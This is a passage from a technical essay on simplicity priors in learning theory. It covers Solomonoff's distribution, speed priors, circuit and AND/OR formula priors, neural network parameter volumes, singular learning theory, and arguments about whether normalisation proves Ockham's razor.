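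Convergence therefore guarantees that the choice of machine will stop mattering only for a prior that nobody can compute, and anyone who approximates that prior loses the guarantee.

One response is to accept only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events. They would then all rule out some computable sequences in advance, which is an extra assumption about the world. Solomonoff's distribution was meant to assume only computability.

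Another response is that a person can hold Solomonoff's prior and use approximations only for calculation, as an engineer believes that a circle's circumference is π times its diameter but calculates with 3.14. This would solve the problem if a person or machine could hold an uncomputable prior. It seems doubtful that anything with finite resources can, but that depends on what it takes to hold a prior, which philosophers have not settled.

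Subjective Bayesians can accept the argument's conclusion because they already think a prior expresses personal opinion. I find the argument convincing as an objection to the claim that Solomonoff's theory supplies a prior that is both universal and usable.

The objection is much weaker for circuits on k input bits, because the record can have at most 2^k rows and a depth-weighted or size-weighted prior gives every function a positive weight. Putnam's construction still produces a function on which the majority method is wrong in every row, but that function has a small positive weight of at most 1/2^(2^k).

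### Charging for running time

Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, proposes a computable alternative that gives slow programs less weight. It builds on FAST, a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−L) steps, where L is the program's length in bits, so each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. Solomonoff's distribution corresponds to the limit of infinitely many phases, and no computable number of phases reaches it. Schmidhuber objects that the distribution assumes unlimited computing resources.

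He postulates instead that all outputs that take FAST longer than t to compute should have a combined probability proportional to 1/t. Since the phases double in length, their masses should halve, and this gives the speed prior:

S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 1/2^i × (the sum of 1/2^L over the programs that output x in phase i).

The phases thus have the same probability masses as the levels of depth, each half the one before. One can draw an output from this prior by tossing a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, the time limit is 2^i steps. The machine then runs a program whose bits come from further coin tosses, and each bit it reads halves the limit. The expected running time is infinite, because each extra toss before the run doubles the time limit and halves its probability. The average size of a formula under the depth-weighted prior is infinite for the same reason.

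Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) show in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that a program of L bits that runs for t steps contributes about 1/(2^(2L) × t) to Schmidhuber's prior. They propose a variant in which it contributes 1/(2^L × t). A program of 100 bits that runs for a million steps contributes about 2^-220 to the original prior and about 2^-120 to the variant. In both, doubling the running time halves the contribution.

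Filan and colleagues also worked out how well the two priors predict and how long they take to compute. In the table, n is the length of the sequence, and "polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence computable in polynomial time | order of log n | order of log n |
| Extra loss on random sequences from a source that is easy to compute | unknown | at most order of √(n log n) |
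| Time to approximate the prior, any sequence | at most exponential | at most doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | at most exponential |

Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time on all sequences. The proof reuses Putnam's construction. If a fast algorithm could approximate the prior, another fast algorithm could produce a sequence that the approximation mispredicts at every step. This contradicts the fact that the prior makes few errors on any sequence a fast algorithm produces. Filan and colleagues note a parallel with Solomonoff's distribution, which learns every computable sequence but isn't computable itself.

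A speed prior therefore gives up universality to gain computability. It assumes that a fast computation produced the data, and it fails on some sequences that take longer to compute. Schmidhuber applies this assumption to the whole universe and concludes that apparently random events such as radioactive decay must follow a hidden pattern generated by a short, fast program. The mathematics of the prior gives no evidence for this bold claim about physics.

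### Programs compared with circuits

A circuit has no loops, so it always produces an output. Circuits require choosing a set of gates instead of a universal machine, and switching gate sets has a small, known effect on circuit size. For example, replacing AND, OR and NOT gates with NAND gates at most triples the size.

But this factor multiplies the size of a circuit, whereas changing the machine adds at most a constant to the length of a program, by the invariance theorem. Tripling a circuit of a million gates adds two million gates, each of which lowers the circuit's weight, so the choice of gates is less troubling for small circuits. An interpreter of 1,000 bits adds the same 1,000 bits to any program, which is a small share of a very long one, so the choice of machine matters less there.

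Each circuit also handles only one input length, while a single program can compute parity for inputs of any length. With four NAND gates for each XOR, the parity of 20 bits takes 76 gates, and the penalty under Wyeth and Sturtivant's prior is at most about 950 bits. For a 1,000-bit input, the same design takes 3,996 gates, and the penalty is at most about 95,000 bits. The program stays the same length, and a speed prior adds only about ten bits to its penalty if it runs for a thousand steps and about twenty if it runs for a million.

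Wyeth and Sturtivant acknowledge that their theory doesn't extend easily to infinite sequences or sequences of unknown length. They answer that people usually have to predict only finite sequences, since lifespans are limited. That is true, but people often don't know a sequence's length in advance, and they want to apply what they learned from short inputs to longer ones.

A short program can also become an enormous circuit if it runs for a long time, because the standard translation builds gates for each step. The smallest circuit that computes the same function isn't always large, though. Wyeth and Sturtivant point out that a program that prints a whole truth table does unnecessary work if we only want one row, and that circuits should be compared with programs that compute a single row from its input. Eric Allender's measure KT does this by adding a program's length to its running time.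 KT is related to the size of the smallest circuit, but Wyeth and Sturtivant suspect that the two measure different things.

### How much data programs can save

In *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022) ask how many fewer examples a learner needs when it uses programs instead of circuits. Their learner picks the shortest description that fits the examples. It succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a function that is right on nearly all inputs.

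The number of examples the learner needs depends on L, the length of the shortest description of the true function. The learner never picks a longer description, so it chooses among fewer than 2^(L+1) of them. A function that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs fits m random examples with probability below 0.95^m. Multiplying this by the number of descriptions gives an upper bound on the chance that any such function fits all the examples. For L = 100, about 1,500 examples bring that chance below 1%, and for L = 1,000 it takes about 14,000.

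Pinon and colleagues define the gain as the number of examples needed with circuits divided by the number needed with programs, for the function where this ratio is largest. With k input bits, they prove the following:

| Programs allowed | Gain over circuits |
|---|---|
| No practical time limit | at least of order 2^k / k |
| Time limit of order k^c, with c above 1 | at least nearly proportional to k |
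| The same time limit, counting only gains provable from description length | at most of order k^c × (log k)² |

In the other direction, any advantage of circuits over programs that can be proved from description length is bounded by a constant, because a program can contain an interpreter for circuits, which adds a fixed number of bits.

The exponential gain in the first row comes from an artificial function. A short program goes through all functions of k bits until it finds one that no small circuit can approximate, and then computes that function. The program has a fixed length but takes an extremely long time to run, so this case is weak evidence about learning in practice.

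The nearly linear gain comes from parity. A fixed program computes parity for every k, so the number of examples needed with programs stays below a constant. With circuits, a small circuit can fit any small set of examples. If the number of examples grows more slowly than k, that circuit eventually has too few gates to read all k bits. Changing any bit changes the parity, so a circuit that doesn't read one of the bits is right on exactly half of the inputs.

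Nobody knows whether the gain under a time limit can grow faster than k, and answering this would settle other well-known problems. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the gain never grows faster than about k, then P and NP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. If someone proves from description length that the gain does grow faster, then some problem in P needs circuits whose size grows faster than the input. Researchers have not proved this even for a problem in NP.

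Pinon and colleagues leave out the time it takes to find the shortest description. Their bounds therefore compare only how much data the two kinds of learner need, and a learner that needs less data because it searches through programs may need far more computation.

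## Equal weights at one fixed size, and neural networks

A depth-weighted or length-weighted prior divides its probability among infinitely many levels, each with finitely many members. A prior could instead put all its probability on one level, such as all programs of exactly a million bits, and divide it equally among them. This case is relevant to neural networks because a network has the same number of parameters throughout its training. Equal weights on a finite set always add up to one, but what anyone can learn with them depends on what the set contains.

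If a prior gives equal weight to every function of k input bits, the record gives no information about unseen inputs, as with the sixteen functions of two inputs. Each row of the record rules out half of the remaining functions, so the functions that fit n rows have total weight P(S) = 1/2^n, whatever outputs the rows contain. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses this number as a baseline when measuring how often neural networks with random parameters fit n labels.

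### Equal weights on programs of one length

Each string of L bits gets the weight 1/2^L. A machine reads a string from the left and stops as soon as it has a complete program. The small machine from before has the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111. With L = 10 there are 1,024 strings, of which 512 begin with 0, 256 with 10, and 128 each with 110 and 111. The four programs therefore get shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same weights that a penalty on length would give them, even though all the strings have equal weight.

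This works because a self-delimiting program of l bits leaves L − l bits that the machine never reads. Those bits can take 2^(L−l) values, so the program's share of the strings is 2^(L−l) / 2^L = 1/2^l. A function computed by such a program has an induced prior of at least 1/2^l, and more if other programs also compute it. L cancels, so strings of a billion bits give the same share as strings of a thousand, provided the program fits. The only difference from Solomonoff's weighting of programs is that programs longer than L bits get no weight. If a 1,000-bit program computes the true function, the majority method makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

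The unread bits are essential. Suppose a different machine treats its string as a truth table, so that for four input bits it looks up the output in a 16-bit string. Every string then computes a different function, so equal weights on strings are equal weights on functions, and the record again provides no evidence about the outputs for unseen inputs. Both machines use strings of one fixed length, but only the first lets a simple function leave part of its string unused.

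Idle gates can play the same role in circuits. Suppose a circuit on two inputs must have exactly twenty gates, some of which may be idle. By the earlier count for Wyeth and Sturtivant's circuits, the first four gates can be wired in 4 × 9 × 16 × 25 = 14,400 ways, and in 32 of them the fourth gate computes XOR. The other sixteen gates can be wired in any way, and any of the 22 gates and inputs can be the output. XOR therefore gets at least 32 / (14,400 × 22), or 1 in 9,900, not counting circuits that compute it at a later gate or in another way. Equal weights on the 65,536 functions of four inputs would give XOR only 1 in 65,536. The gap becomes enormous on larger tables, although the share from circuits also falls as the number of inputs grows.

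### Does a length penalty count simplicity twice?

If simple functions already get more weight because more programs compute them, then also penalising long programs might count the same advantage twice. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises this worry and works through an example with dead code, which is program text that never runs.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints x1, while the shortest program that prints x2 has 2,000 bits. We can pad the first program to 2,000 bits with dead code. If it takes G bits to mark where the dead code ends, the other 1,000 − G added bits can take any values, which gives 2^(1000−G) programs of 2,000 bits that print x1. There may be only one program of that length that prints x2. So if all 2,000-bit programs have equal weight, x1 seems to get far more weight than x2, even without a length penalty.

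The penalty cancels this lead. Under Solomonoff's weighting each padded program weighs 1/2^2000, so all of them together weigh

2^(1000−G) / 2^2000 = 1/2^(1000+G).

The original program weighs 1/2^1000. With G = 20, the padding raises the weight of x1 by about one part in a million. Dead code can have other lengths too, but the machine must distinguish the markers for different lengths, so the markers form a prefix-free set. By the Kraft inequality, the values of 1/2^G then add up to at most 1, so padding of all lengths together can at most double the weight of x1. The program for x2 can be padded in the same way, and the ratio between the weights of the two outputs stays at about 2^1000.

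Another prior gives equal weight to all programs below a huge maximum length, such as 10^90 bytes. If the maximum is N bits, about 2^(N−1000) programs print x1 and 2^(N−2000) print x2, up to a factor for the markers. The ratio is again about 2^1000, but this time all of it comes from the padding. Simplicity therefore counts once under either prior. It would count twice, making the ratio 2^2000, only if we also multiplied each output's equal-weight prior by a length penalty.

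The person who asked the question concluded that exponential decay with length is "almost baked into the setup". That is true of machines that skip or ignore bits, including any ordinary programming language with comments, but not of the machine that reads truth tables. The conclusion therefore depends on the language as well as on equal weights.

### Random formulas of AND and OR gates

A formula has no idle gates, but it can contain redundant parts. For example, "x AND (x OR y)" equals x whatever y is. Whether equal weights on large formulas favour simple functions therefore depends on how often such redundancy occurs. Mathematicians have worked this out for formulas of AND and OR gates.

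*Some Typical Properties of Large AND/OR Boolean Formulas* (Lefmann and Savický, 1995) gives equal weight to all binary trees with m leaves, where each gate is an AND or an OR and each leaf is an input or its negation. As m grows, the share of trees that compute any given function converges to a positive limit. By contrast, the shares for deep NAND formulas swing between AND and NAND forever.

In *And/Or trees revisited* (2003), Chauvin, Flajolet and colleagues gave another proof, which makes it possible to calculate the limits in simple cases. They also studied a prior over formulas of all sizes, which generates each formula by coin tosses. Heads gives a leaf with a random input or negated input. Tails gives a random AND or OR gate, and the procedure repeats for each of the two formulas beneath it. The process stops with probability one. All formulas with the same number of leaves get the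 same weight, so the prior is size-weighted. The total masses for formulas with one to four leaves are 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and 5/128.

Gardy and Woods (2005), in *And/or tree probabilities of Boolean functions*, list exact values for both distributions. For two inputs they are as follows.

| Functions | Leaves in the smallest formula | Coin-toss prior, each | Limit of large formulas, each |
|---|---|---|---|
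| Constant 1; constant 0 | 2 | 8.6% | 20.9% |
| x; y; NOT x; NOT y | 1 | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| The eight functions that need one AND or OR gate | 2 | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| XOR; "x equals y" | 4 | 0.06% | 0.23% |

XOR comes last in both columns. But the order doesn't depend only on size, because in large formulas a constant is three times as probable as a bare input. Large formulas have many places where an input can be combined with its own negation, as in "x OR NOT x", which makes the output constant.

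The link to simplicity becomes sharper as the number of inputs k grows. Kozik (2008), in *Subcritical pattern languages for and/or trees*, proved a conjecture by Gardy and Woods that the limit for a function f behaves like

P(f) ≈ B / k^(L+1),

where L is the number of leaves in the smallest formula for f and B is a constant that depends on f. Constants count as having L = 0. If we double the number of inputs, the probability of a single input falls to about a quarter, and that of the XOR of two particular inputs falls to about 1/32.

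In bits, the negative log probability of f is about (L + 1) × log2 k. Naming one of k inputs takes log2 k bits, so this is close to the number of bits needed to name the input at every leaf of the smallest formula. Equal weights on enormous formulas thus produce something like a description-length prior without an explicit penalty.

Kozik's result describes a fixed function as the number of irrelevant inputs grows. For a fixed number of inputs, the known bounds are far apart. Lefmann and Savický proved that P(f) is at least (1/4) × 1/(8k)^(L+1). Chauvin and colleagues improved the upper bound to one that shrinks like e^(−cL/k²) for some constant c, so it is weak unless L is large compared with k². Gardy and Woods raised the lower bound, but for XOR on two inputs their bound is still about 0.000002, a thousandth of the true value.

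The exponent also depends on how one measures size. Daxner and colleagues allowed gates with more than two inputs and counted gates as well as leaves. Their limit behaves like 1/k^L, with L measured this way, so the two constants keep a fixed share however many inputs there are. Under Kozik's formula, that share tends to zero as the number of inputs grows. The difference comes from the shape of the trees. In a typical large tree of the kind Daxner and colleagues studied, about √k leaves sit directly beneath the output gate, enough that they quite likely include both an input and its negation.

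*And/or trees* shows when the preference for small formulas disappears. If the leaf nearest to the output gets ever further from it as the trees grow, the limiting distribution contains only the two constant functions, each with probability one half. This happens with balanced trees, whose leaves all have the same depth, and with random binary search trees. In uniformly drawn trees, some leaves stay close to the output, where a single input can still affect the result. Equal weights on large formulas therefore favour simple functions only for some tree shapes.

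The record with f(1,1) = 0 and f(0,1) = 1 shows how such choices affect predictions.

| Prior on two-input formulas | f(0,0) = 1 after the first row | f(1,0) = 1 after both rows |
|---|---|---|
| NAND formulas, weighted by depth | 95% | 67% |
| AND/OR formulas, coin-toss prior | 73% | 12% |
| AND/OR formulas, limit of large size | 42% | 28% |

All three priors favour functions that are simple by their own measure, but their predictions differ. After the first row, large AND/OR formulas make another 0 slightly more likely than a 1, because so many of them compute the constant 0. After both rows, the AND/OR priors predict a 0, while the NAND prior predicts a 1. NOT x is a single leaf in an AND/OR formula and NAND needs a gate, so the AND/OR priors give NOT x more weight.

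### Logic functions composed in layers

*Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) gives an exact formula for the earlier layered machine of random functions, which collapses to constant functions as its depth goes to infinity.

The formula follows from the effect of one layer. Suppose the output node's truth table has i ones among its 2^k rows. Inserting a layer of random functions beneath that node sends each possible input to a random row of its table, so each row of the new truth table is 1 with probability i/2^k, independently of the others. Inserting more layers makes the number of ones drift at random until the table is all ones or all zeros, after which it can't change.

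The collapse is slower with more inputs. With six input bits, the constant 1 has a probability of 0.1% after nine layers, 5.6% after 27 and 48.4% after 243. Before the constants hold most of the probability, functions whose tables have very few ones or very few zeros become much more probable than typical functions. Fink counts such tables as simple because they compress well, and suggests that this bias may explain why neural networks tend towards simple functions.

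That suggestion is hard to accept as it stands, because a function's probability in this machine depends only on how many ones are in its truth table. XOR and the input x both have two ones in four rows, so they are equally probable at any depth. With three added layers, each has a probability of 2.3%, while AND has 3.0%. A learner with this prior can discover that a function is mostly 0, but can't connect outputs with particular inputs. After it sees one 0 and one 1, the next output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whichever inputs produced those two outputs. Neural networks do learn which inputs matter, so their preference for simplicity must depend on more than the number of ones.

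### Neural networks as algorithms of fixed size

A neural network calculates its output using a fixed arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses only a small part of that data.

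This has led some people to object to applying any prior over circuits or programs to neural networks. Gradient descent searches over the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time never change, so it doesn't compare short programs with long ones or small circuits with large ones. On this view, Solomonoff's distribution, speed priors and circuit priors are all irrelevant, and researchers should look at how real networks generalise.

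The reply is that one can easily restrict these formalisms to algorithms of a fixed size. People who raise the objection have asked what such a version of Solomonoff's theory would look like. One version puts equal weights on all strings of L bits, which favours short programs exactly as much as a length penalty does. So a network's fixed size doesn't rule out a preference for short programs, but it doesn't guarantee one either, since the machine that reads truth tables also has a fixed size and favours no function over another. The dispute is about whether simple functions take up a larger share of a network's possible parameter settings than complicated ones do.

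Parameters are real numbers, so we have to compare volumes instead of counts. Consider a tiny network whose output is a × b × x, with a and b drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. Settings with ab within 0.01 of zero, where the network nearly ignores its input, fill 5.6% of the square of possible settings. That is eight times the 0.7% filled by settings with ab within 0.01 of one half, where the network uses its input. The share near zero is larger because when a is almost zero, b can be anything, just as the unread bits of a program can be anything.

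*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) connects this to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 work on flat minima, which are parameter settings surrounded by a large region of settings with similarly small error. Much later work has found that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. The 2025 paper also cites a 2024 result that networks with random parameters compute very simple functions.

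### Bounds for Bayesian learning with networks

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives limits on prediction error for fixed-length programs and then for networks. The learner sees inputs one at a time and, after each, gives probabilities for a yes-or-no label. Its loss in bits is calculated as before.

For programs, the prior gives equal weight to all strings of T bits. If the shortest program that generates the labels has C bits, with C at most T, the learner's total expected loss is at most

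C + the unavoidable loss from randomness in the labels.

This holds for any number of examples. To make the method computable, Bushnaq stops every program after a fixed number of steps and limits its memory. The true source may exceed these limits, but the learner still does as well as any program within them, up to that program's length in bits.

For networks, the prior is uniform over a cube of parameter settings. Let w* be any setting in the cube and ε any tolerance, and let V be the share of the cube whose settings agree with w* to within ε bits on the log-probability of each label for every possible input. Then over N examples the total expected loss is at most

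log2(1/V) + N × ε + the expected loss of w* itself.

The proof uses only the settings in the region that V measures. Each of these loses at most ε bits more per prediction than w*, which adds up to at most N × ε over N examples. The first term comes from the region's prior weight, V. Suppose V is 1/2^300, ε is 0.01 and N is 1,000. The learner then loses at most 310 bits more than someone who knew w* from the start, or about a third of a bit per example.

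Unlike most results in statistical learning, Bushnaq's bounds don't assume that training examples and later examples are independent draws from one distribution, so they also cover a classifier that is trained on outdoor photographs and then used on indoor ones. They do require exact Bayesian updating over all settings. They also require agreement with w* on all inputs that might occur, which can make V very small.

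The bound for networks also holds for any other family of functions with parameters, including polynomials, so it can't show that V is large when w* computes something simple. Bushnaq states the missing steps as two conjectures.

- A learner that uses time-limited programs predicts about as well as one that uses a given network, apart from the bits it takes to describe the network's architecture.
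- A learner that uses a network predicts about as well as any short program within the time limit, apart from a constant that depends on the architecture.

He expects something like the first to be true, because a universal machine with enough time can simulate a network. He thinks the second is false for networks in general, because many can't simulate a universal machine. It might hold for recurrent networks, which feed their results back in as inputs, or for transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) when they write out intermediate steps, since both can simulate a time-limited universal machine. But the proof turned out to be harder than he had hoped.

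Bushnaq's earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, treated this connection as an immediate consequence of the other steps, but a long reply disputed that. If we round the parameters to finitely many values, the earlier limit of log2(1/w) bits applies, but it holds for every prior, even one that doesn't favour simple functions. Kolmogorov complexity enters only if the chosen weights depend on it. If the parameters are continuous, the prior affects only a term that stays constant as data accumulate, while another term grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. According to the reply, that growing term should be the main concern.

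### The learning coefficient

The growing term comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameter settings can compute the same function. The term measures how fast the volume of good settings, those whose average loss is within ε of the best, shrinks as ε decreases. The volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

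When every parameter matters separately, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be much smaller when only certain combinations of parameters matter. For example, in the network a × b × x, only the product ab matters, so λ is 1/2 instead of the 1 it would be if a and b mattered separately.

Watanabe's formula concerns the evidence Z, the probability that a model gives to n observations, averaged over its prior:

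−log Z = n × L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded in probability.

Here L is the average loss of the best setting on the data, the logarithms are natural, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the small network, m is 2 if the true slope is zero and 1 otherwise, which is another sign that constant functions take up extra volume. In larger models, λ matters most. With a million observations, the term λ log n is about 10,000 bits for a model with 1,000 separate parameters, but only about 1,000 bits if λ is 50.

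*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) shows that this formula also gives an upper bound on the negative log probability of data under Solomonoff's distribution M. A sum over programs can be related to an average over continuous parameters because an integral is the limit of sums over small cells, and a program can work through those cells.

The construction is a single machine that runs on random bits and produces data as the model would. In an example with two parameters, the machine generates the first observation from the centre of the square of settings. It then picks one quarter of the square at random and generates the second observation from that quarter's centre. For the third, it narrows the choice to a square one eighth as wide as the original. These regions shrink fast enough that the log-probability of observation t is off by at most 1/t². The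 errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, so the machine's probability of producing the entire data set is within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, of the evidence Z.

This machine is one of the programs that contribute to M, and its description has a fixed length, so

−log M(data) ≤ −log Z + a constant.

The constant covers the description of the model and doesn't grow with the data. The inequality holds for every data set if the following conditions are met:

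- the parameters lie in a bounded region, and there are finitely many possible observations;
- each observation has a probability above some positive minimum at every setting;
- these probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and a program can compute them and the prior.

Replacing −log Z by Watanabe's formula further requires independent draws from one distribution and several technical conditions on the model.

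The inequality holds in only one direction. If data has a short description using a network, it also has a short description under Solomonoff's distribution, up to the constant. This resembles Bushnaq's first conjecture without the time limit. It does not support the second, since data with a very short program may still need a long description using any network of a given size.

### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

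These results all describe a learner that weighs every parameter setting by its posterior probability. Gradient descent instead follows one path from one starting point. It can reach a solution only if a series of small improvements leads there, so the volume of a region matters little if no such path exists.

The clearest case is an output that is the parity of some unknown subset of 50 input bits. There are 2^50 subsets, and a wrong one fits each random example with probability one half. After 60 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is 2^50 / 2^60, or about 0.001. A Bayesian learner who knew that the rule was a parity would have found it by then, and ordinary linear algebra also finds it quickly. Gradient descent struggles because changing part of the guessed subset doesn't show whether the guess has improved. *Proof idea* cites parity as something that Bayesian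 learning can do and SGD can't.

For other tasks, the two may behave more alike. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues put forward the volume hypothesis, which says that networks generalise well because good solutions take up more volume than bad ones. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, they tested it with a method called Guess and Check, which draws random parameters until a network fits the training data. This samples exactly from the posterior. On very simple tasks, it generalised about as well as gradient descent.

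Guess and Check is only practical with few examples. If random networks fitted labels no more often than random functions do, fitting 30 labels would take about a billion attempts. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* points out that random networks may favour constant outputs. Such networks can fit a small training set with mixed labels less often than random functions do, and so need even more attempts.

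Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) avoid this limit with a proof in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* They study matrix factorisation, a simple stand-in for neural networks in which the model is a product of matrices. As the matrices become wider, Guess and Check generalises worse and becomes provably worse than gradient descent. They believe this is the first case where this has been proved. Modern networks are very wide, so the result is awkward for the volume hypothesis, though matrix factorisation leaves out much of what real networks do.

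Experiments on neural networks had seemed to disagree about the volume hypothesis. In one group of experiments, random parameters that fitted the training data generalised poorly. Another group estimated volumes with techniques from molecular physics and supported the hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the two groups had used training sets of different sizes. They tested sizes in between, using a sampling method that estimates how many parameter settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had binary parameters, so the settings form a finite set with equal weights, much like the L-bit strings.

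Gradient descent generalised better than random sampling across several architectures and data sets, but its advantage generally shrank as the training data grew. Equal weights on parameter settings therefore seem to explain more of a network's generalisation when there are many examples. With few examples, where a prior should matter most, the path that gradient descent takes also contributes substantially. These measurements come from binary networks, and it is not yet known whether large networks with continuous parameters show the same pattern.

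## Whether normalisation justifies a preference for simplicity

Weighting by depth, size or program length gives very complex algorithms very little weight. Any proper prior on infinitely many algorithms has to do the same eventually, and some people see this as a proof of Ockham's razor. The forum post *A Proof of Occam’s Razor* makes the case in roughly these steps:

1. There are infinitely many algorithms.
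2. Their weights are never negative and add up to one.
3. So for any positive number e, at most 1/e algorithms weigh e or more.
4. Each level of complexity contains finitely many algorithms.
5. So the weights tend to zero as complexity grows.
6. So anyone with a proper prior must, in the end, favour simple algorithms.

For any positive weight e, at most 1/e algorithms can weigh e or more, because the total weight cannot exceed 1. For example, eleven algorithms weighing at least 1/10 each would total at least 1.1. This limit allows up to 256 formulas to weigh 1/256 or more, but under the depth-weighted prior on two-input NAND formulas, only the 38 formulas of depth at most 2 do.

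The weights then have to tend to zero. For any e > 0, only finitely many algorithms weigh e or more, so any algorithm more complex than all of these weighs less than e. If the simplest level contains finitely many algorithms, all with positive weights, then one of those weights is the smallest, and beyond some level every algorithm weighs less than that. If the simplest level contains infinitely many, there is no smallest weight, so there may be no level beyond which every algorithm weighs less than all the simplest ones.

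A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument assumes countable additivity, since de Finetti's lottery gives every algorithm the same weight of zero. With that assumption, the first five steps are sound. The conclusion is also true, but only in a sense too weak to rule out much.

### Priors that favour complex algorithms

Suppose a prior gives 90% to one NAND formula of depth 40 and distributes the other 10% according to the depth-weighted prior. The weights still add up to one and tend to zero. Yet the deep formula has 36 times the weight of the bare input x, and its code length is about 0.15 bits, down from about 1.4 trillion under the depth-weighted prior.

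This prior is odd but fairly harmless. Once a row of data contradicts the deep formula, the remaining weights have the same ratios as under the depth-weighted prior. For any other function, the limit on mistakes rises by at most log2(10), or about 3.3.

Another commenter suggested a worse prior, in which the simplest algorithms that together hold 99% of the weight get a combined weight of 10^−20 instead. Under the depth-weighted prior, these are the formulas of depth at most 6, and the change divides the weight of each by about 10^20 (66 bits). With twenty inputs, the limit on mistakes for a function with a formula of depth 1 rises from 10 to 77. The weights still tend to zero, as the proof requires.

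The proof also doesn't establish where the decline begins. A reader of *A Proof of Occam's Razor* imagined a level of complexity, W, above which hypotheses are too complex for any being in our universe to think of. The decline may start only above W, in which case the theorem has no bearing on any hypothesis anyone will ever consider.

Normalisation limits the average weight of the algorithms at each level, because N algorithms with a total weight of at most one weigh at most 1/N on average. There are more than four trillion two-input formulas of depth 5, so under every proper prior the negative base-2 logarithm of their weight averages at least 42 bits. This limit comes only from the number of formulas, not their depth, so it applies to any other set of that size. It also constrains only the average, so one formula of depth 5 could still hold nearly all the weight.

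### Other orderings

The proof works for any measure that gives each value to only finitely many algorithms, even if the measure has nothing to do with simplicity. One commenter invented "flubbity", which equals one million minus complexity for algorithms with complexity below a million, and complexity for all others. Someone who favours low flubbity prefers the most complex algorithms below a million, and may never need one above that threshold. Their weights still tend to zero as complexity grows, because only finitely many algorithms have a flubbity below any given value.

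The post's author accepts this and sees it as an advantage, because people use different measures of simplicity in different contexts. We expect a short mathematical description of a ball's path, but we prefer "a person walked here" as the explanation for a human-shaped footprint in the mud, although a mathematical description of a person would be enormous. The author also wanted a result that holds for every logically consistent prior. But a result that holds for every proper prior can't be a reason to choose one of them over another. *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025) aims to cover every model that can be written in a Turing-complete language. A proof that singles out simple models would have to use more than normalisation.

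Normalisation even guarantees that every computable prior sometimes conflicts with description length. Since the weights tend to zero, some algorithm on the list is the first to weigh less than 1/2^1,000,000. If a short program can compute the prior, another short program can search the list for this algorithm, which therefore has a short description despite its tiny weight. Under the depth-weighted prior on two inputs, this algorithm is the first formula of depth 20. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* makes a similar point using Berry's paradox, a puzzle about numbers defined by their lack of a short definition.

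### Algorithms and functions

Predictions depend on the weights of functions, and there are only sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs. Normalisation doesn't force weights on a finite set to decline. Each function has infinitely many formulas, so a proper prior on formulas can give the functions any weights, including equal ones.

A person can prefer shallow formulas, never giving a formula more weight than a shallower one, and still learn nothing about unseen inputs. No function has more than six of the 38 formulas of depth at most 2, so we can add 90 formulas of depth 3 to give each of the 16 functions exactly eight. If each of these 128 formulas has a weight of 1/128, every function has an induced prior of 8/128 = 1/16, and data on some inputs never change the predictions for others. We could also take a little weight from the 90 formulas and spread it over all the remaining formulas,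 so that every formula has a positive weight and the functions stay equal.

Data also can't test a preference between formulas that compute the same function. The depth-weighted prior makes NAND(x, y) 1,408 times as probable as its double negation, and this ratio stays the same no matter how much data we collect.

### The case for including every program

A better argument for Solomonoff's distribution assumes that a computable process generates our observations. A universal machine can then reproduce them if it runs the right program. We don't know which program that is, so we give every program a positive weight and use the data to eliminate the wrong ones. For the weights to be normalised, they must eventually decline with length.

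This is a good reason to include every program, but it isn't a reason to prefer the weights 1/2^L or a familiar universal machine. Weights that rise with length up to a billion bits and fall afterwards would also include every program.

The invariance theorem, the usual reply, doesn't determine which machine to use when we have limited data. If we chose a machine on which the known laws of physics have a short program, we would be using the evidence for those laws to set a prior that is supposed to come before it. If we instead required the machine to be simple, we would have to measure its simplicity using either another machine or the intuitive notion of simplicity that the theory was meant to make precise.

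*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether this free choice makes complexity subjective. A commenter there thinks every language has a bias. For example, English makes it easy to describe minds, while Turing machines make it easy to describe grids of cells that change by fixed rules.

### Whether coin tosses are a neutral start

Defenders of the weights 1/2^L can appeal to the coin tosses that produce them. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, acknowledges that any weight that decreases with complexity could be chosen, so Ockham's razor alone doesn't fix the rate, but fair coin tosses do. Solomonoff argued that all inputs of the same length should be equally probable because we have no reason to prefer any of them, which is an application of the principle of indifference. Short programs then get more weight only because more input strings begin with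 them.

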